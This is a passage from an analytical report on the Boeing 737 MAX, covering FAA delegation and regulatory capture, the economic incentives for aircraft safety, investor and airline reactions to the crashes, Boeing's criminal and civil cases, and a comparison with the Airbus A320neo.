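In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure from colleagues and managers. Of the more than 520 who took part, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and four in five of that group had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, respondents mentioned workload, schedules and confusion about having two roles. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

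About 200 of the 520 respondents, or 39 percent, reported pressure. If Boeing had as many representatives in 2016 as in 2019, only about a third of them answered, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Even if no one else felt pressure, those 200 would be roughly one representative in seven.

The survey has more serious limits as evidence about the crashes. It covered Boeing's representatives generally, and a person can feel pressure without approving anything unsafe. There is also no comparable figure from another manufacturer, which would be needed to argue that the pressure was worse because Boeing was the only American maker of large airliners. The comments about schedules do not establish whether Airbus was the reason for those schedules.

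Muilenburg pointed out to Congress that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. That is consistent with more than a quarter being afraid to report it.

FAA employees felt pressure too. A contractor surveyed the agency's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 of 7,147 replied. Among those who worked on aircraft certification, 56 percent thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to going "to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The staff were surveyed after two crashes and much bad publicity, which may have made their answers more negative.

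### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years, and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. A review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, relying on the emergency instructions it had already sent to pilots, and expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019.

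The House committee's staff describe this as a forecast of one crash every two years. That overstates the immediate danger implied by the FAA's figures, because most of the 4,800 aircraft had not been built yet. If each flew for 30 years, they would fly 144,000 aircraft-years in total, and 15 crashes would mean one every 9,600 aircraft-years. With about 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July, the chance of a crash would have been between 2 and 3 percent. That is still a high risk in an industry where U.S. airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

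The assumption about pilots was the weak point. At one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the 240 or so MAXs that Boeing had delivered by October 2018 should have flown for about 40 years before losing one to MCAS. They lost one in less than 18 months. Only two crews were then known to have faced the failure in service, and one of them had crashed. Neither crew had received the FAA's instructions, so the agency had some reason to hope that later crews would do better, but it could not be sure. It also did not know about the Boeing pilot who had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

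Officials gave inconsistent explanations afterwards. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, told the House committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the accident at the time. He then wrote that, before the estimate was complete, the agency had already decided MCAS needed a new design. Ali Bahrami, who was in charge of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. In February 2019, he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

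The FAA refused to give the committee its internal messages about the estimate. Without them, nobody outside the agency can tell whether officials were thinking about Boeing's deliveries or its competition with Airbus. Bahrami did say that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things.

### Dependence or haste

The House committee's staff accuse the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Each of the two readings about competition offers a reason why this might have happened.

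According to the lost-competition explanation, the FAA came to depend on Boeing because it had no other large American manufacturer to regulate. If the FAA held up a Boeing airliner, no domestic rival could fill the orders, and the federal government, of which the FAA is part, would bear the harm to jobs and exports. FAA engineers also had no other American company's work on large airliners to compare with Boeing's. The rivalry explanation is that Congress and the FAA sped up certification through delegation so that Boeing could keep pace with Airbus.

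Congress wanted certification to run more smoothly, and in 2012 it passed a law requiring the FAA to work with industry on improving the process. In response, the FAA set up a committee chaired by Bahrami and a Boeing employee who worked on delegated certification. The FAA then planned to expand delegation and make approvals faster and more predictable.

However, the timing of these changes does not fit the race with the A320neo very well. The FAA created the delegation system five years before Airbus launched that aircraft, and completed the later reorganisation in July 2017, four months after certifying the MAX. The House committee's staff mention manufacturers' wish for faster approvals when describing the changes, but do not mention Airbus.

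The FAA's decision on the MAX's rudder cable is more evidence of deference to Boeing. FAA specialists feared that fragments from a broken engine could cut the cable, which controls the rudder. Engine debris had crippled a DC-10 in 1989, and 112 people died. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against accepting the MAX's design, but the agency's managers accepted it.

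Boeing also removed a copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA agreed. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. That June, an FAA employee objected that the agency was delegating the safety assessment only because it could not "support the airplane delivery schedule".

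An earlier case involved the 787's lithium batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel box, but that managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who rejected the idea. The FAA required an enclosure only after two battery incidents grounded the fleet in 2013. The agency had certified the 787 in 2011, so its managers were deferring to Boeing before the MAX was designed.

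These cases suggest that the FAA was reluctant to inconvenience Boeing, but they don't establish that Boeing's lack of a domestic rival was the cause. In 2018 four American aircraft manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own products, so Boeing was not alone in checking itself. The best evidence of special treatment is the international panel's observation that the FAA let Boeing accept its own certification plans, and that this did not seem common elsewhere. But the panel had not examined other manufacturers thoroughly.

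Bahrami's career is similarly ambiguous evidence. He spent ten years at McDonnell Douglas before joining the FAA, left in 2013 for a trade association that represents Boeing and many other companies, and returned to the FAA in 2017, so he missed most of the MAX's certification. A regulator can also recruit from industry and grow close to it no matter how many manufacturers there are.

Boeing's influence over the FAA seems to have continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again (*Wicker Releases Committee's FAA Investigation Report*). The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing had already misjudged.

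On balance, the evidence fits dependence on Boeing better than a campaign to beat Airbus, but a staff shortage might explain much of that evidence without either. An agency with two dozen engineers for all of Boeing's aircraft would have had to delegate heavily even if McDonnell Douglas had survived, and it would have had two large manufacturers to oversee.

### The special committee's defence of delegation

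Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao appointed five experts in April 2019 to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. Their *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the proper process. They called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and warned against dismantling it. They also asked a wide range of people whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for an entirely new type certificate, and reported that every expert said no.

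The committee wanted the FAA to examine how several small changes to an aircraft might combine, to test assumptions about pilots more carefully, and to deal with concerns about pressure on the representatives.

The committee's defence of the FAA is weaker than it looks, because the committee called its own approach "collaborative, not investigatory". MarketBeat (2020) reported that the committee did not consider it part of its job to examine the emails in which Boeing employees talked about hiding problems from regulators. The committee described MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, which had flown safely for 200 million hours. Boeing employees had agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders in much the same way. The committee also cited the falling death rate on American airlines, which leaves out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign.

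A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told a Senate committee that the conclusion about a new certificate was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required the aircraft to meet newer rules, including those on crew alerts. The Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it found that the process had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS, and that Boeing's arrangements did not make its representatives independent enough.

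The special committee also urged Congress to recognise that delegation "allows U.S. industry and innovation to thrive". Those who blame competition with Airbus can cite this as official concern for competitiveness, although the committee wrote it after the crashes and did not mention Airbus there.

### The 2020 law and delegation since

Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said the report dispelled the idea that the certification system was broken, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The committee's Democratic leaders, however, were planning a bill to take away some or all of Boeing's delegated authority.

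The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in December 2020, kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each new representative. It also introduced fines for managers who interfere with these representatives. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Before it delegates approval of critical features, the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react. If these rules had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to disclose the stronger MCAS.

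The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not yet certified the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, and warned that it might cancel the largest, the 737-10. Congress then lifted the deadline for both, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. The episode is consistent with either reading, because Boeing developed the 737-10 to compete with a large and popular Airbus, but its threat carried weight partly because no other American company could build a substitute.

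Delegation also covers the final check on each finished aircraft, which is separate from approving a design. The FAA took these checks away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did them in alternate weeks and reached similar findings, so the agency announced on 17 July 2026 that Boeing could again do them all (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The alternating weeks were a sensible test, though Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare the results. Whoever did these checks, they would not have caught MCAS, because it was part of the approved design.

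The FAA has been slower to change some of the rules that did matter to MCAS. By mid-2026 it had still not completed two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations. One was to update the rule on how new technology fits into old aircraft designs, and the other to set clearer procedures for the group that decides on pilot training. In October it certified the 737-10, after what Holloway (2026) described as years of delay (*FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

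## Whether customers, investors and courts punished Boeing

Regulators can make a manufacturer careful, and so can the prospect of financial losses after a crash. The manufacturer may lose orders, its share price may fall and it may be sued, so managers who foresee these losses have a reason to pay for safety in advance. Competition affects both the size of the losses and the cost of safety.

### When safety pays

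Suppose a manufacturer is considering a precaution, such as testing more pilots in a simulator or redesigning a piece of software. If its managers care only about profit, they will take the precaution when

Δp(L + sV) > c + d

The left side is the expected benefit of the precaution. Δp is how much the precaution reduces the probability of an accident. L is the firm's liability after an accident, including fines, damages and compensation. V is the firm's future profit, and s is the share of it the firm would lose because customers went elsewhere. On the right side, c is the direct cost of the precaution, and d is the profit the firm would lose to a rival because the precaution delayed its product or made it harder to sell.

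More competition can push this decision either way. If customers have another supplier, s is higher and an accident costs more. But a rival ready to take orders also raises d, so delay costs more too. Competition also tends to reduce V by lowering prices, so the firm has less to lose.

The numbers below are illustrative, not an estimate of what Boeing faced. The precaution costs $0.5 billion and cuts the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points, and future profit is $40 billion. That profit is at least plausible for the MAX, since a backlog of 4,000 aircraft was worth $48 billion to $60 billion at Moody's estimate of $12 million to $15 million each. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

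| Firm | s | d | Total cost | Benefit if L = 2 | Benefit if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1: does not invest | 1.0: invests |
| Duopolist whose customers can leave | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1: invests | 2.0: invests |
| Duopolist whose rival is sold out | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3: does not invest | 1.2: invests |

With low liability, only the duopolist whose customers can leave takes the precaution. It would do so even with no liability, but by a narrow margin. It would then stop if future profit fell below $36 billion or if the cost of delay rose above $0.5 billion. The duopolist whose rival is sold out needs the largest liability, more than $14 billion, to take the precaution. The monopolist needs only $10 billion because it loses nothing by being late.

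Boeing could lose orders by being late and yet keep them after a crash because airlines were less free to switch by the time of the crash. In 2011 they were still choosing between the A320neo and whatever Boeing might offer, but by 2018 they had signed contracts, and Airbus had a long queue of its own.

Raising liability to $20 billion makes all three firms invest, so the law can substitute for missing competition. But spending $0.5 billion to cut the risk of an accident by 5 percentage points benefits society only if one would do more than $10 billion of harm.

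Analysing a sensor failure or testing a few more pilots would have cost Boeing a few million dollars, not the half a billion in the illustration. Even the monopolist in the table would have paid a few million if its managers believed the risk was 5 points, but Boeing's engineers evidently believed it was close to zero.

The training promise could still have changed the decision. If the precaution itself cost almost nothing but put at risk the $400 million or so that Boeing might have owed Southwest, the monopolist would take it, because it had made no such promise. The duopolist with a sold-out rival would refuse, because the $400 million cost would exceed the $300 million benefit. That result favours the rivalry reading, though it depends on managers having weighed the risk at all.

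### Reputation and price in economic theory

In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that future profit can keep a firm honest when buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. Such buyers will pay a firm they trust somewhat more than the cost of production. A firm that secretly cuts quality saves money once but loses that extra profit on every later sale, so it maintains quality as long as the extra profit is large enough. If competition drives the price down to cost, the firm has no extra profit to lose and no longer has this reason to maintain quality.

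Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, review what models of imperfect competition imply for product liability. In the simplest case, the number of rivals doesn't affect how safe a firm makes its product. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose the level of safety that minimizes its cost per unit, including expected damages, and that level is the same for a monopolist as for a firm with ten competitors. But that reasoning applies to precautions that cost a certain amount per unit. A firm pays to write better software only once, so it has more reason to do so if it expects to sell thousands of aircraft than if it expects to sell fifty.

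Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, found that the effect of competition depends on the form it takes. If rivals' products become more alike, prices fall, a good reputation is worth less, and the law has to impose more liability to make up for it. If the number of rivals grows, a good reputation is also worth less, but a firm saves less by neglecting safety. Because these two effects oppose each other, the best level of liability can rise and then fall as firms enter. Chen and Hua also argued against making the manufacturer pay for all the harm, because buyers might then take less care. Airlines are buyers whose care affects safety, since they maintain the aircraft and train the pilots.

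The 737 MAX and the A320neo are close substitutes for an airline that has no existing fleet of either, which in this theory weakens the incentive to protect a reputation. The theory is less helpful on whether a third manufacturer would have made Boeing safer. With a third manufacturer, each firm would sell fewer aircraft, but the savings from neglecting safety would not shrink if they came mainly from design. The effect that partly offsets the weaker incentive might therefore be missing.

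### How investors react to crashes

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so a fall after a crash is a rough measure of L + sV. Economists estimate the fall with an event study, which compares the change in the share price around an event with the change one would expect given how the rest of the market moved.

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, applied the method to aircraft manufacturers. According to the Cato Institute's *The Flight from Equity*, he studied 76 crashes between 1966 and 1981 involving aircraft types still in production. In the 19 cases where the manufacturer was at fault, its shares lost an average of 3.8 percent of their value, or about $21 million. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, which suggests that investors also expected airlines to buy fewer aircraft.

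Another 1987 study, by Donald Chance and Stephen Ferris, found no effect on manufacturers, but it did not separate crashes by fault. Manufacturers were to blame for only a quarter of the crashes Chalk studied, so crashes that were not their fault could easily have hidden the effect of those that were.

Chalk's result is better evidence that a penalty exists than that it is big enough to make precautions worthwhile. A precaution that cut the risk of a crash by 5 percentage points would have saved a manufacturer about $1 million in market value, which would not have paid for much engineering even at the prices of the time. The crashes he studied also happened when an airline unhappy with Boeing could buy from McDonnell Douglas and, for part of the period, from Lockheed or Airbus.

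In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein doubted that such losses lead to safer behaviour. They studied airlines, whose shares also move sharply after accidents, and attributed the movements to short-term trading. Managers may well ignore a dip they expect to reverse. But Boeing's chief executive received about half his pay in shares and options, so a lasting fall would have cost him a great deal.

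### Boeing's share price after 2018

The crash of Lion Air flight 610 did not stop investors from pushing Boeing's shares to a record high. The shares reached $440.62 on 1 March 2019, according to a case study by Sousa (2025). That was four months after the first crash and nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

Investors may have blamed the airline for the first crash. A later study by Krieger and Chen found that manufacturers' shares usually fall by about half a percent after an accident, then keep falling if the manufacturer might be responsible and recover if it is not (summarised in Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025, *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*). To react this way, investors need to know who was at fault. Boeing did not describe MCAS to airlines until November 2018, so few investors can have understood its role before the first crash, and many probably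 still didn't afterwards.

Investors reacted much more strongly to the second crash. Boeing's shares fell by about 11 percent in two trading days, cutting its market value by roughly $27 billion. In the illustration, an expected loss of that size would have persuaded all three firms to invest. The loss was large enough to justify more care, but it came too late to influence the aircraft's designers.

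Witting (2020) found that investors reacted negatively to both airlines and manufacturers after the 2018 and 2019 crashes. The only manufacturers studied were Boeing and Airbus, so the finding is little help in judging whether investors expected Airbus to benefit.

The evidence from 2024 is clearer. Cró and colleagues examined eight incidents and announcements involving Boeing aircraft that year, none of them fatal. The largest effect came after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a panel on 5 January. From the day before to five days after, Boeing's shares did 10.95 percent worse than expected and Airbus's did 8.53 percent better. On average over all eight events, Boeing's shares did 6.30 percent worse than expected and Airbus's did 3.86 percent better.

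Those averages probably overstate the effect. Three of the events fell on 7, 8 and 11 March, so the study counts much of the same decline three times. Cró and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for the overlap but not the averages. Counting the three as one event, and using the largest of the three values, reduces Boeing's average loss to about 5.3 percent. On 11 January, Airbus also announced record orders for 2023, which may explain some of its gain that week.

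Investors seem to have expected Airbus to profit from Boeing's problems, as a rival should in a competitive market. But Airbus was already building aircraft as fast as it could, so investors presumably expected it to gain from higher prices or from orders for delivery in the distant future.

### Customers who stayed

Boeing lost far more deliveries after the crashes than Airbus gained. Boeing and Airbus reported the annual figures below. For 2026, Boeing's total to the end of October comes from Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026), and Airbus's comes from *Airbus muss bis Jahresende noch rund 250 Jets ausliefern*, on the German site airliners.de.

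| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50 |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31 |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22 |
| 2021 | 340 | 611 | 36 |
| 2022 | 480 | 661 | 42 |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42 |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31 |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43 |
| 2026, to October | 524 | 621 | 46 |

In 2019 Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft than the year before, and Airbus delivered 63 more. In 2024, after the Alaska Airlines accident, Boeing's deliveries fell by 180 and Airbus's rose by 31. In both years Airbus's increase was only about a sixth of Boeing's decrease, and Airbus had planned to raise production anyway. Most of the airlines that did not get a Boeing aircraft waited instead of getting an Airbus.

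Many airlines would have had little choice, because Airbus ended 2018 with 7,577 aircraft on order, more than nine years' work at that year's rate. That figure is an average, and an airline could get an A320neo sooner if another buyer gave up its place or a leasing company sold one. But an airline that wanted dozens of aircraft soon could not expect to get them from Airbus.

The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months, and aircraft contracts typically let a buyer cancel without penalty once delivery is about a year late. In 2020 customers cancelled more than 600 MAXs, roughly one in seven of those on order. That share overstates how many left because of safety, since the pandemic had reduced air travel and airlines wanted fewer aircraft of every kind. One in seven is much closer to the s of 0.1 in the illustration than to the 0.5.

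In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, IAG, the owner of British Airways, signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Its short-haul airlines flew mostly Airbus aircraft, and its chief executive wanted a second supplier so that he could negotiate better terms. His use of competition nevertheless supported the manufacturer whose aircraft had just crashed twice. An airline that fears a monopoly has a reason to keep the weaker of two suppliers in business, whatever the cause of its weakness.

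Airbus did not press its advantage as hard as it might have, either. The blog essay *Why Did The Boeing 737 Max Crash?* quotes a Reuters report that Airbus was "wary of exploiting Boeing's misery", and argues that neither company wants to upset a comfortable duopoly. A simpler explanation is that Airbus had few aircraft available for early delivery. Airbus also depended on public confidence in flying and in regulators, which a campaign about safety could have damaged.

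By 2026 Boeing's order book had more than recovered. In October 2026 it took 165 orders with no cancellations, its best October since 1997, and 150 of them were for the MAX. From the start of 2025 through October 2026, Boeing won 1,956 net orders and Airbus won 2,194, which gave Boeing 47 percent of the two companies' combined total. At the end of September Boeing had a record backlog worth $745 billion, including more than 6,300 airliners.

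Airbus's order backlog has not shrunk either. In October it took 202 new orders (trend.at, *Airbus vor hektischem Endspurt*, 2026) and delivered 74 aircraft. Its monthly record is 138 deliveries, set in December 2019 while the MAX was grounded (Corry, *Airbus needs 160 to 166 aircraft deliveries in December*, 2026).

### The bill for the grounding, and the rescue Boeing declined

The grounding cost Boeing more than any payment a court has ordered it to make. In January 2020 Boeing estimated it at over $18 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines and $6.3 billion in higher production costs. Airlines could claim compensation because regulators had stopped them from flying the aircraft they had bought.

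Little of Boeing's bill came from customers switching to Airbus, so a monopolist would have faced much the same bill if regulators had grounded its aircraft. In the illustration, a cost this large acts like a high L and makes every firm invest. Boeing's managers would presumably have spent a few million dollars on further tests if they had expected such a cost, but they had little reason to expect it because regulators rarely ground a whole fleet. The FAA had grounded the 787 in 2013, but only for about three months.

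The possibility of a government rescue could have weakened this incentive, because L and sV both shrink if managers expect the state to cover their losses. The pandemic tested whether the state would do so. In March 2020 Boeing asked for at least $60 billion in support for American aerospace manufacturers, and Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for companies important to national security, which most observers took to mean Boeing. David Calhoun, who had replaced Muilenburg as chief executive, said he would look elsewhere if the Treasury demanded shares in return. On 30 April Boeing sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors and said it would not take government money.

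Boeing turned down a government loan and borrowed at its own expense, which seems to count against Khan's claim that it is too big to fail. But the government probably still helped it borrow. Investors may have lent so much to a company with a grounded aircraft and few customers partly because they expected the government to step in if necessary. The Federal Reserve had also just promised to buy corporate bonds, which made it easier for all large companies to borrow.

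Shareholders eventually suffered too. In October 2024 Boeing diluted their stakes by selling $21 billion of new shares, about half as much as it had spent on buybacks between 2013 and early 2019.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a charge and later drop it if the company keeps certain promises. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million.

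Prosecutors based the fine on Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain does little to deter a company, because the company breaks even if caught and comes out ahead if not. Compensation makes the total much larger, but Boeing would have owed the airlines money even without a prosecution.

Prosecutors charged no senior managers. They charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

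The families had not known that prosecutors were negotiating with Boeing. In February 2020 the Justice Department had told a representative of some of them that there was no criminal investigation, and it later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, describes what followed. A district judge decided in 2023 that the department had broken the law by not consulting the families, but he attributed this to officials' mistaken legal view that people who died in the crashes were not victims of the fraud. He held that he had no power to change the agreement. An appeals panel then told the families it was too early to appeal.

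In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. That exposed the company to prosecution again. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal in December, partly because of a clause about considering diversity when choosing an independent monitor.

His refusal ended up helping Boeing, Fortune (2025) reported. The two sides renegotiated for six months, during which Donald Trump returned to office, and the new deal contained no guilty plea. In a non-prosecution agreement of 29 May 2025, the government promised to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and improvements to safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November, according to the Justice Department's case page, *The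 Boeing Company*.

The families appealed again and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that their complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, and that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied their right to be consulted about the 2025 agreement. It said it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), their lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. The court declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing still has no conviction over the MAX, but the government can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

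A conviction could have been expensive, because the government can refuse contracts to companies with criminal records. The Defense Department would have struggled to do without Boeing, and it could have granted an exception. In the third quarter of 2026 the Navy chose Boeing to build its next fighter aircraft. The lost-competition explanation predicts that the military's dependence on Boeing would protect the company, but there is no direct evidence that it led prosecutors to drop the charge. American prosecutors also make similar agreements with large companies that have many domestic rivals.

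### Families and shareholders in the civil courts

Most of the victims' families settled privately with Boeing. In August 2026, a federal jury awarded $29 million to a family that had not settled, for the death of a United Nations engineer on flight 302 (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). Paying that much for each of the 346 people who died would have cost Boeing about $10 billion, roughly the amount at which the monopolist in the illustration starts to invest. The private settlements were probably smaller on average. Both crashes also involved foreign airlines outside the United States, and families in such cases often struggle to get before an American jury.

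Shareholders have had mixed results in court. In 2021 a Delaware court let them sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed a ruling that let investors sue as a group over Boeing's alleged concealment of the MAX's problems (Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*). The next month a Delaware court threw out a new claim against current and former directors and officers over the Alaska Airlines accident (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

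### The door plug and the production limit

The Alaska Airlines accident is one test of whether these costs had made Boeing more careful. On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of the deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 soon after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Renton had opened the panel, known as a door plug, so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the work. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

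Boeing's production problems went beyond the missing bolts. Cró and colleagues report that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in an audit of MAX production after the accident, and that inspectors found 97 cases in which it had allegedly not followed requirements.

Boeing lost more than $18 billion over one safety failure and still had serious problems in its factory less than five years later. One possible reason is that the two failures had little in common. The crashes gave Boeing a strong reason to examine its flight-control software, but not necessarily to check its paperwork on rivets. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers during the pandemic.

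Punishment may have made things worse. By 2024 Boeing had large debts and badly needed to deliver aircraft. Kini and others, cited by Cró and colleagues, found that heavily indebted companies tend to spend less on quality and have more product recalls. The simple condition leaves out this effect because it assumes that a firm can always afford a precaution that would pay for itself.

Customers influenced Boeing more after this accident than their orders suggest. In March 2024 the heads of several American airlines asked to meet Boeing's directors without Calhoun, and within days he announced that he would step down by the end of the year. The airlines could not easily switch to Airbus, but they could complain to the board that had appointed him. His departure may have had other causes, including pressure from regulators and investors.

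The FAA applied a more direct penalty. In January 2024 it limited Boeing to 38 MAXs a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing had built 52 a month before the crashes. At Moody's estimate of the profit on each aircraft, building 14 fewer would cost Boeing $168 million to $210 million a month, so the 2021 fine equalled five or six weeks of lost profit. In practice the limit cost Boeing less, because it could not have built 52 a month in 2024. For much of that year it built fewer than 38, partly because it had slowed production to fix defects and partly because of a strike.

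There are signs that quality has improved. The FAA raised the limit, and in 2026 it gave Boeing back responsibility for the final checks on its aircraft. Boeing delivered 43 MAXs in September 2026 and 32 in October. But it reported a larger third-quarter loss than analysts had expected, because of supply problems and production delays in its airliner division (BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026)). If Boeing is now more careful, that is probably due more to the FAA than to airlines' freedom to buy elsewhere, since that freedom hardly changed.

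The limit worked even though Airbus had no aircraft to spare, so it is useful in a duopoly with long queues. But it also hurt Boeing's customers. Ryanair, which relies almost entirely on Boeing, had to accept delays to 30 percent of the aircraft it had ordered and cut its planned flights.

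## Other aircraft and spacecraft that test the two explanations

When Boeing designed the MAX, it had a strong rival abroad, no large rival at home, and managers who had adopted new financial habits since the merger. The MAX alone cannot show which of these mattered because all three were present, whereas other programmes had only some of them.

To test the two explanations, we need to state each simply enough that it could be proved wrong. The simple rivalry explanation is that a manufacturer racing a competitor builds dangerous aircraft. The simple lost-competition explanation is that manufacturers are careless when they have few competitors and careful when they have several. Few people would defend either claim in this form, but arguments that apply the MAX case to other industries often depend on one of them.

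Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the rate of hull losses, meaning accidents that destroy an aircraft, for most types of large Western jet up to the end of 2025. The MAX has had two, both fatal, or 0.27 per million departures. This rate understates the risk of the original design, because most of the MAX's roughly 7.4 million flights came after Boeing had corrected MCAS. The MAX had made about half a million flights before the grounding, so the rate then was about four per million.

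### The Airbus A320neo

Airbus designed the A320neo while competing with Boeing, and its position was similar to Boeing's. It had no other competitor, was the only large manufacturer in Europe, and was partly owned by the French, German and Spanish governments. Both simple explanations therefore predict that the A320neo would be dangerous.

The Airbus A320neo has a very good safety record. Boeing lists one fatal hull loss in about 25 million departures, or 0.04 per million. FlightGlobal reported that in this accident, a LATAM aircraft struck a fire engine during take-off at Lima in November 2022. The dead were firefighters. *World's Safest Aircraft For 2024 Named* (Thomas, 2024) mentions a second fatal collision with a ground vehicle that year. Neither collision was related to how the aircraft flew.

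When an accident has not happened in n flights, its true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). For crashes caused by the A320neo's design, that limit is about 0.12 per million flights. The corrected MAX has had no fatal crash either, but it has made only about 7 million flights, so its limit is about 0.43 per million. These figures show that the A320neo is safer than the original MAX, but not that it is safer than the current one.

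Airbus had an easier job than Boeing because the A320 already had room for larger engines and used fly-by-wire controls. The pilot's sidestick sends electronic signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The stick feels the same however air flows around the engines, so Airbus needed no extra system to correct the control forces. The computers already limited the angle of attack, using three sensors and ignoring any one that disagreed with the other two.

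That arrangement can still fail much as MCAS did. In November 2014, two of the three sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze after take-off from Bilbao. The computers ignored the one good sensor and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew recovered. About a month later the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for this failure.

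In 2019 Airbus found that the A320neo software's protection against pitching up too far was weaker than intended in certain conditions, and EASA made airlines restrict how they loaded the aircraft. In November 2025, after a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command, Airbus called for immediate changes to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft during one of the busiest travel weekends of the year in the United States. Airbus was competing with Boeing throughout, but pilots and regulators learned of these problems before anyone died from them.

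Technology may explain more of the difference than management does. Fourth-generation jets have fly-by-wire and computer limits on the pilot's commands. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts their ten-year fatal accident rate at 0.04 per million flights, compared with between 0.12 and 0.14 for third-generation jets, among which Airbus counts the 737. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells only fourth-generation aircraft. The third-generation figure also includes the MAX crashes, and older aircraft more often fly for airlines with fewer resources.

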